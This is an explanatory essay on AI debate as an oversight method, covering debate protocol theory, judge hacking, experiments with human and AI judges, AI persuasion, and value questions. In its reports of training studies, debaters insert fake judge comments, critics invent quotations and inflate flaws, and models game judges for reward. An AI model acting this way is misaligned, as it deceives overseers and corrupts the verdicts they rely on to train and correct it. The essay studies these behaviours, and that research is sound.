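These rules remove the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims that must all be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and the whole argument has no chance. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, she will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Alice has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, so he no longer has to find the false subclaim.

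Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who keeps her average score down using computing power comparable to hers. The comparison is loose, because Bob's work grows with 2<sup>3q</sup> for q subclaims, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

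An honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. In the first version of the paper, an error in the definition of stability undermined the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

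Alice is now the honest debater who can lose. If every good argument she can find is fragile, Bob can beat her by giving her subclaims low probabilities, even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish a true fragile argument from a false one. That is probably the right choice for training, where rewarding false answers teaches an AI system to give more of them, but developers would still be discarding some correct answers.

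### Fifty papers out of ninety-nine

In October 2026 Li, Xun and Chen, now working with Jonah Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he works out from the structure of the argument, and they continue with that one until they reach a claim a person can judge.

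One of their examples is a claim that everyone has agreed to accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. With 99 papers, the claim needs 50. Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of catching a lie, slightly more than 1/4. Eleven such checks would catch at least one lie more than 95 per cent of the time.

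If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie is enough to create a false majority. A random check may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie, and Bob might have to read all 50 papers.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
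| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

With a sensitivity limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers.

To calculate the sensitivity of any argument, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. He gives each of Alice's 66 papers a weight of 1/17, because overturning the majority takes at least 17 errors, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. If a conclusion survives errors in any 5 per cent of the subclaims, its sensitivity is at most 20. Chen and colleagues used a condition of this kind to remove the need for a second debater.

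Deciding whether a single paper is correct may take more than one debate. If the argument has d levels and the sensitivity is at most ρ at each, a wrong Alice loses a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>, whatever she does. For three levels and a sensitivity of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch her 95 per cent of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would instead mean checking 970,299 final claims.

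Honest play is now each debater's best strategy on every question, no matter what the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also doesn't need to know which papers are bad, only how the conclusion depends on them. But both debaters and the judge have to accept that dependence beforehand. A scientist who thinks one careful experiment outweighs 50 poor ones would reject the majority rule, so the debate could not begin.

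The protocol gives Bob little help against Alice's argument with 1,024 claims. Each claim depends on two others that must both be true, so the sensitivity is only 2 at each of the ten levels, but the chance of catching her in one debate is still 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024. Developers would need about 3,000 debates to be 95 per cent sure of catching her, which is more work than having someone check every claim.

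### Why better rules will not be enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgment remains an oracle that answers one question at a time. The 50 papers illustrate why. In one world, all 50 support the claim. In another, any one of them is wrong, and the majority disappears. A checker who has looked at m papers chosen at random has an m/50 chance of noticing the difference. To be right at least 95 per cent of the time in both worlds, the checker has to look at 45 or more.

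If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, a checker who may be wrong with probability ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>d</sup> answers. This count includes the answers that Bob works out himself by predicting what a person would say, so giving him more of the work does not lower the minimum. The bound holds even if he can see the whole argument at once. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different questions, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

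To get past this limit, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgments are related. Shamir's single-prover method needs a formula, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment to supply one. A weaker assumption might be enough. If people who accept one clause in a contract always accept similar clauses, the debaters could infer many answers from one. Someone would then have to show that people are that consistent, which is partly a question for psychology. Li and colleagues also leave open whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

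### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

All these guarantees concern what a person would judge, even if that judgment is wrong. In the caffeine example, three quarters of raters might wrongly think a sound study is flawed. Alice's estimate of three quarters would then be accurate, and she would win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

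*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris et al., 2026) argues that developers need to know how accurate a judge is on the worst claims a debater can steer her to, not how accurate she is on average. A judge who is wrong about 10 of the 1,000 claims that might end a debate is right 99 per cent of the time on a claim picked at random. But Alice chooses how to divide her argument, and if training has taught her to end up at one of those ten claims, the judge could be wrong every time. Winning this way, by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, is called judge hacking.

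Presentation can have a similar effect. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues report an experiment in which rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries whose members have different biases. If three judges are each wrong about 1 per cent of claims, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about only 3 claims in 10,000. Among a million possible endings, Alice could still win dishonestly at about 300, compared with 10,000 if the judges all shared the same blind spots.

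Finding judges with different blind spots is difficult, especially among AI models, which often make the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues point out that building the best panel would require knowing which questions each model gets wrong, but developers don't have that information when they use the panel.

The 2026 study of human and AI judges also offers some early evidence for diverse juries. Its researchers gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and then had them discuss it. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. In panels with only one model, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Conformity was a particular problem in single-model panels. In groups of three, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, while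 those who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 per cent of the time. The diverse judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

### Winning with carefully chosen truths

Even with a perfect judge and a correct verdict, a debate can influence what people believe about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, correctly argues that it is, but she also wants the judge to think that poor maintenance caused the damage. If more than one piece of evidence would win the debate, she can pick the one that also suggests neglect.

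The town council might reach the right decision in a debate about safety, then begin the dispute over who pays for repairs half convinced that its contractor was to blame. The contractor took no part in the safety debate, so it had no chance to show photographs of the overweight trucks. Bob had no reason to bring them up, because they would not have made the bridge any safer.

Holland and colleagues study a more technical version of this, using doubly-efficient debate. Alice must report a probability at each step, and the rules must tolerate small errors, so she can nudge every report slightly up or down depending on some hidden fact. Small enough nudges change her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. But the amount of information the record contains about that fact grows with the number of steps and with the square of the nudge's size.

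With the protocol's own constants, this result covers nudges of at most about 0.04 percentage points in the simplest case. By a rough calculation, Alice would need millions of steps with nudges that small to convey the answer to one yes-or-no question, but she could convey it in one step by choosing which crack to show the judge. The result also measures only how much the judge could learn about the hidden fact, not whether she ends up with a false belief.

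Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob object when Alice's reports have been off in the same direction over many steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not deliberate nudges, so an average over 100 steps can reveal nudges ten times smaller than a single step can. If the average covers enough steps, an honest Alice still wins at least 60 per cent of the time when she is right, while an Alice who keeps nudging wins less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the judge has to do more work to check the longer record.

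This does not help in the bridge case, where each of Alice's statements is true and there is no error to average. Developers could reward Bob for pointing out what Alice left out, but every argument leaves out a lot, and the judge would have to decide which omissions mattered. More simply, the council can hold a separate hearing about who pays, in front of someone who did not watch the first debate, and let the contractor choose its own evidence.

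## Has AI debate helped judges reach the truth in experiments?

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they already know. They show a judge the debate, ask which side is right, and count the correct verdicts. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. If judges do just as well with a consultant, the second debater hasn't made them more accurate.

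Irving and his co-authors ran the first test in 2018, on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that tried to recognise a digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Tests with people and long texts went less well at first. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions.

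Later researchers let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judge. In this setting, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were people. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also got good results with AI debaters, and human judges answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time. But the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Some of the gain therefore came from debaters showing the judge evidence she lacked, rather than helping her reason about evidence she had. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and judges who read a debate did not consistently beat judges who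 simply answered the question themselves.

### People as judges

People often come to a debate with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims such as "homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks". Each person answered before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant.

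| Judges | Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

In the paper, people with mainstream views ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and most of the remaining difference comes from consultants talking people out of correct answers. Among sceptics, the difference between the two procedures was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

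The consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. When a consultant argued against a judge's initial answer, judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 75 per cent of the time, but judges who had started out right kept their answer only 49 per cent of the time. Since the researchers told consultants to defend the false answer about half the time, the good and bad effects roughly cancelled out.

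That design makes consultancy look worse than it might be in practice. If an AI adviser that chooses its own answer is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always believes it will be right just as often. If a coin toss decides which side the adviser must defend, the same judge will be right only half the time. Assigning sides also leaves untested the main hope behind debate, which is that it will make AI systems honest. When one debater must defend the truth, an experiment can test only whether the judge recognises it.

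Rahman and colleagues also gave the debaters reference sources that the judges could not see, so their result may partly reflect the extra evidence, as in the reading experiments. María Victoria Carro and colleagues removed this advantage in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They ran five experiments with 507 people, using 100 pairs of statements they had written about little-known developments in science and technology, each with one true statement and one false. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. A person who thought no supersonic airliner had ever flown would probably pick the false statement, that the policy only supported exploratory research. About half the participants in each experiment started with a mistaken belief of this kind.

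In the main debate experiment, each person read one debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Readers' accuracy rose significantly in the statistical sense, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy experiment it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

The rise is less impressive than it sounds, because the debate group's accuracy started below chance. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. If all 92 had tossed coins, they would have had about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least 53 right. Another of the five experiments, in which people read a debate before discussing it in small groups, provides better support. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the debate. That rise was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of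 tests they ran, but accuracy ended further above chance.

Judges were also right more often when they were more confident. Across these two experiments, 61 per cent of all final answers were right, compared with 74 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A supervisor could use the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to someone else.

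Carro and her colleagues' evidence doesn't support their conclusion that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. People who read a debate on one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on the questions they answered beforehand. The score of 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers point out that it was almost the same as the final score in the main experiment, but the groups were so small that the true difference could plausibly be 13 points or more in either direction.

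The researchers also combined individual answers from the debate experiments into group votes. Simple majority votes were correct 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When more confident judges got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant, but they come from reanalysing the same answers, so they are not independent confirmation that debate works. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Developers can therefore save money by collecting votes instead of arranging meetings.

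### Judging someone more persuasive than any person

A judge might do well with today's debaters and still be helpless against much more persuasive ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

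AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much money for a children's charity as professional fundraisers.

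The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel the partner had lied or made things up.

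These were conversations about policy, with one persuader and nobody to contradict it, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, both sides can be equally fast and skilled, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. In Khan's experiments with hidden texts, optimising debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. Still, a judge who cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones may have the same trouble when one debater accuses the other of making something up. And if one debater makes 37 claims, an opponent limited to 100 words per turn cannot answer them all.

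The encouraging results with human judges therefore depend partly on how the debates were set up. Carro's debaters had to be brief, and nobody had trained them to persuade that kind of judge. Training that rewards winning would reinforce whatever persuades people, and the persuasion study suggests that sheer volume does. The AI's average effect did shrink from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but that would not help a judge who has to decide on the same day.

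### AI models as judges

Training requires so many verdicts that the judge will usually have to be another AI model. Carro and her colleagues also had AI models judge their debates, with mixed results.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
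| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

In this table, only GPT-5.2's gain and the large loss by Gemma, a small Google model, are statistically significant. Most of the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so a debate could add little information and might lead them to abandon correct answers.

The researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief about each topic, so that the judges would have something to learn. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate then mostly strengthened whichever belief the model had. Judges with a true belief went from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent correct, and those with a false belief from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. Debate did more to correct Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. It's unclear how much this resembles a person changing her mind. The researchers told the model to answer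 from its assigned point of view but also to revise that view if the debate gave good reasons, so a model that stuck to its belief may have been following only the first part. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, those judges did better than the people, with up to 78.5 per cent correct.

Panels of seven AI judges, all copies of one model, were not significantly better than panels of three. Requiring three copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mainly because majorities that had been right changed their verdicts.

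Elasky and colleagues tried to find out why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a solver can work out a rule from a few examples. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree with the solution or attack it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, there was no critic, and the proposer defended an answer it had chosen itself. This is a fairer comparison with debate than making the proposer defend a random answer.

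They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 70 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 41 out of 100. The researchers also read samples of the judges' reasoning to see how often judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

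| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, with consultancy | Judge checked, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

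Debate helped three of the five pairs. In all three, most of the improvement came from identifying wrong solutions, which is the more useful kind for training. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, but the gain was still significant.

In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had nothing useful to add. These judges also checked solutions less often once a critic was present, and tended to summarise its comments instead. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge treats the critic's objections as claims to verify. Since both conditions failed in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help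 a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds results from mathematics, says that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

A critic far more capable than the judge may also be a problem, because the judge can't follow its objections. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if each model supervised a slightly stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the rate fell in every game as the supervised system got stronger. Carro and her colleagues suspect that debate works best when the debaters know more than the judge but the judge can still follow them. That would explain why their results for AI judges were so uneven, although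 their human judges, who were probably furthest behind the debaters, did benefit.

Nearly all the benefit in Elasky's experiments came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. On the programming problems, running two consultants instead of one used more computing power but did not close the gap. So a developer who only wants to check an answer could ask for one independent critique and skip the rebuttals. The judge could already see the whole problem and solution, so the debaters had no long argument to narrow down. The results therefore do not contradict the theory that longer debates can settle harder questions.

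### What happens when winning is rewarded

None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained against the judge. Debate was originally meant for training models, and training gives a model many chances to learn what a judge gets wrong.

Judges can accept many wrong answers when there is no opponent. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained models on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded them for answers that an AI judge accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20 per cent.

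Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern with two small models and several judges. With one of the weaker judges, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent, and by the end the judge accepted almost everything it wrote. Better judges were fooled less but still made mistakes. The strongest small judge accepted a neat solution to a problem about three children's drawings, even though it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of the judge's approval, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge was the reason it had failed to improve.

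In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at the task. RLAIF is training in which an AI model's verdicts supply the reward. One debater, again called Alice, solves a competition mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. A weaker model then judges eight times whether her final answer is right. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model learns both roles, and the judge never changes. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

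Without Bob, Alice soon found ways to mislead the judge, whose approval kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 60 per cent of the way through training she did so in almost every solution. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, accuracy rose and stayed up. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without him and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded Alice for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the last two figures, or about 45 per cent.

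A gain of two points is small, and the researchers consider the lack of a decline more important. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training there. Slower training may explain some of this stability. With two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained Alice on only half of each batch, so she had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. But slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

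The result depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques got longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Limiting length also brought the AI persuaders down to human level, and it has the same drawback here, since some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

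Even with the limit, Bob rarely conceded anything by the end of training, because he earned more when Alice lost. Early on, he had often confirmed correct solutions, as his instructions required. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of the problem and claimed catastrophic flaws in bold or capital letters. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and capping its answer at 50 words, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution.

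Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy with the weakened judge almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. With Kenton's normal judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had also found rebuttals useless, but their judges read finished debates, and the team warned that rebuttals might still be valuable in training.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026. In that experiment, the model that proposed solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the test. Wells's model could already solve most of the test problems at the start, so it had little to learn about solving or criticising them. This explanation is plausible, but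 the two experiments also used different models and rules. In both, the critic manipulated the judge as far as the rules allowed, so such manipulation seems to be the normal result of this kind of training. Kenton and colleagues draw much the same conclusion about current models and debate rules.

How much this matters depends on what the debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to keep only Alice's first answer. They want Bob to make the strongest case he can, like a defence lawyer, and they accept that he may lie as long as Alice's solutions improve. That makes sense as a training method, but it would be less useful to someone reading the debate to find out who was right, because Bob would tell her that a correct solution was wrong.

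Another of Kenton's experiments is relevant to the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The researchers kept Alice fixed and gave Bob access to the truth during training. Bob learned to recognise whether Alice's solutions were correct reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Knowing the truth was not enough to make him persuasive, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too erratic for him to learn from or because the judge seldom changed its verdict.

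The results were more hopeful when Alice was told to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy ended up about as high as usual, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading. But Alice was only following an instruction to mislead, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to correct.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that did not learn alongside Alice. In 2026 work that they cite, Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. Gould's team imitated training by choosing the best of many responses, which can only select behaviour the model already shows some of the time. If an untrained critic were enough, developers could get much of debate's benefit without creating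 a critic skilled at fooling the judge.

### Questions with an answer key

Nearly every experiment so far has used questions with known answers, because researchers need them to count the judge's mistakes. But debate is meant for questions where nobody has the answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on those questions, because people can disagree about what counts as an error more than they can in mathematics. The known answers can also be imperfect. Carro and her colleagues wrote their own statements about science and technology, and no specialists checked them.

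Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on less clear-cut tasks by using a more powerful model's verdicts in place of known correct answers. The debaters and the judge would be smaller models that never saw those verdicts. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong model's, but it would not reveal mistakes that both make.

The questions in these experiments were also small. A person can read three 100-word turns about supersonic aircraft in a few minutes, and a program can run a solution to a coding problem. None of the experiments had debaters take an argument too long for the judge to read and divide it until they disagreed about a single step. Debate should, in theory, help most with arguments of that kind, which are also the most open to obfuscation.

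## Can AI debate decide questions of value and interpretation?

Judges of the debate about supersonic aircraft were right or wrong depending on what American policy had been in the 1970s. If two AI systems debated whether the town council should close its bridge, or whether the damage to the deck counts as "ordinary wear", researchers could still count how many judges each side persuaded. But before they could count correct verdicts, they would have to decide what makes a verdict correct.

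### Three things a right verdict could be

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, and the philosopher Amanda Askell took up this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). One of their answers is that a verdict is right if the judge would still give it after learning everything relevant, having her biases pointed out, and thinking for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. To aim for it, the debaters have to keep raising points that would change her mind until none are left. A judge who values a prevented death at $7 million might settle on $14 million once she notices how much she pays to avoid risks in her own life. But that verdict would be right only for her, and Irving and Askell expect people to keep disagreeing about what is good even in reflective equilibrium.

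In other cases, they suggest, the right answer depends on a community's standards. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back. One community may think a trustee should return at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. In a debate about such standards, the judge should set her own moral views aside, and the debaters need evidence such as surveys or past rulings.

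This target suits "ordinary wear" if builders and arbitrators already agree on how to use the term. If the term's open texture has left the case undecided, the debaters have no usage to report. The target also gives terrible results when the community is wrong. In a town that accepted slavery, for example, honest debaters would have to conclude that slavery was acceptable.

The remaining possibility is the kind of independent moral truth that realists believe in. Irving and Askell leave open whether such truths exist, but say that this kind of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training". A debate aimed at moral truth would need a judge who could recognise it, at least on the small questions where debates end. Nobody could test the judge's ability to do this without already knowing the answers. If the judge held one false moral premise, both debaters would learn to argue from it.

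### Why judges need studying

Whichever target developers choose, the outcome depends on how the human judge responds to arguments. Irving and Askell compared debate to an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to correct herself may become less biased, while one who likes having her prejudices confirmed will reward debaters who do so. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps above some threshold of ability and does harm below it, but they did not know which side people are on. They proposed experiments, designed with social scientists, in which people play both the debaters and the judge.

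In one informal trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge, who believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions throughout.

They also suggest a way to test debate when only part of the answer is known. In an earlier experiment, economists answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés under names that sounded either white or African American, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. Researchers could have judges read a short debate about each résumé and see whether the gap between the two groups of names shrinks. This is a good test but a limited one, because an employer who unfairly rejected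 everyone over fifty would pass it as long as only the names varied.

Irving and colleagues had already raised a more basic doubt in their 2018 paper. They thought a person could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people are "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments".

Research on persuasion gives some support to this doubt. According to *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), moral judgments depend heavily on intuition and emotion, and reasoned argument without emotional appeal often fails to change them. A short-lived change may also be mere compliance, in which people change what they say but keep their view. Researchers who record a verdict straight after a debate could not tell compliance from a real change of view. Participants in *Humans Correct Their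 Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did give up mistaken beliefs, but these were about technology, and few people hold such beliefs as firmly as their morals.

### Debaters with opinions of their own

Debate rests on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. When a question has an answer key, researchers can treat defending the wrong answer as lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, wanted to test debate on questions without an answer key, so they relied on another feature of lying, which is that liars don't believe what they say.

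So the researchers first had to find out what the debaters believed. They collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some matters of opinion such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that a model answered inconsistently, which left 145. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak way to measure belief.

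In some debates, the researchers had a model read a description of the judge before choosing its side, and they wrote the description to clash with the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would probably favor, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description. The descriptions were fictional, and the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model instructed to be objective.

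In other debates, each model argued both sides of every question. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the side they believed. Carro and colleagues conclude that lying is indeed harder. If so, debate would favour sincere debaters even on moral questions.

Another plausible explanation for the results is that debaters did better when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already held them. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever models were arguing, so it probably had opinions of its own. The debaters had learned from similar text and may have shared those opinions. The experiment cannot rule this out because the researchers left measuring the judge's beliefs to later work. Even if sincerity does win debates, that is useful only if the models' sincere moral views are good.

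The judge was also influenced by speaking order, favouring the second speaker in all but one of the match-ups where the debaters took turns. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. A supervisor who rewarded well-made arguments might therefore reward insincere ones.

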